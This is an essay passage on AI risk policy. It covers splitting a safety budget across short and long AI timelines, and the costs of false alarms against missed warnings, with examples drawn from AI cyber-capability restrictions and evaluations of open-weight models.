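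A small calculation shows how this works. A funder has $B$ to divide between preparing for a short timeline, which has probability $p$, and a long one. If the value of preparation grows with the square root of spending, so that each extra dollar helps less than the last, the best amount $x$ to spend on the short timeline satisfies

$$\frac{x}{B-x} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

With $100 million and a 30% chance of a short timeline, the funder should spend about $15.5 million preparing for the short timeline. Now suppose the funder expects another $100 million, which will arrive too late to help if the timeline is short. Applying the same rule to the combined $200 million doubles the spending on the short timeline to about $31 million, all of which has to come from the money available now.

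The most serious weakness of this argument is that some protections work only when complete. A developer that splits its budget between an isolated data centre and something else may end up with neither. Spreading effort also still requires forecasting, since in the example with later money, a 50% chance of a short timeline would raise the best amount from $31 million to $100 million. Spreading effort works best for a government or a large foundation that can pay for several complete projects, while a company with one security team may have to choose between them.

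### False alarms and missed warnings

When a developer overestimates a danger, users lose benefits, including some of the people the developer meant to protect. In June, Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but even after expanding the project it had admitted only about 200 organizations. The rest had to defend themselves with weaker models. Fable 5's safeguards disrupted users less. At least 95% of early sessions ran without handing any request to the weaker model, though Anthropic expected to block some harmless requests at first. By October it had replaced its partner scheme with three levels of access, so that security professionals who qualified could use its strongest models with fewer restrictions.

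Repeated false alarms also make people stop listening. If each one leads a fifth of the organizations still responding to stop, only about half will respond to the fourth warning. Lambert's main complaint was similar: prominent people had exaggerated when describing Mythos, and their language had reached the federal government.

Missing a real danger is usually worse when the release is permanent. If the developer in the example overlooks a dangerous use of its model, it can stop most of the harm once it notices if the model is hosted, but can only warn people if it has published the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the time to act on such a warning had shortened. The open-weight models it tested in 2025 trailed the best closed ones in hacking by six to ten months, but by mid-2026 the gap was four to seven months. They were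 also cheap to run, with one long simulated attack costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched.

A developer need not sound the alarm whenever it is unsure. It can keep more of its credibility by saying what it expects, by when, and what would show that it was wrong. Graham's estimate of six to 18 months could be checked, and it was roughly right, if a little slow. Anthropic's accompanying warning that the fallout "could be severe" had no date or measure, so Lambert and those who disagree with him still can't settle whether it was a false alarm.
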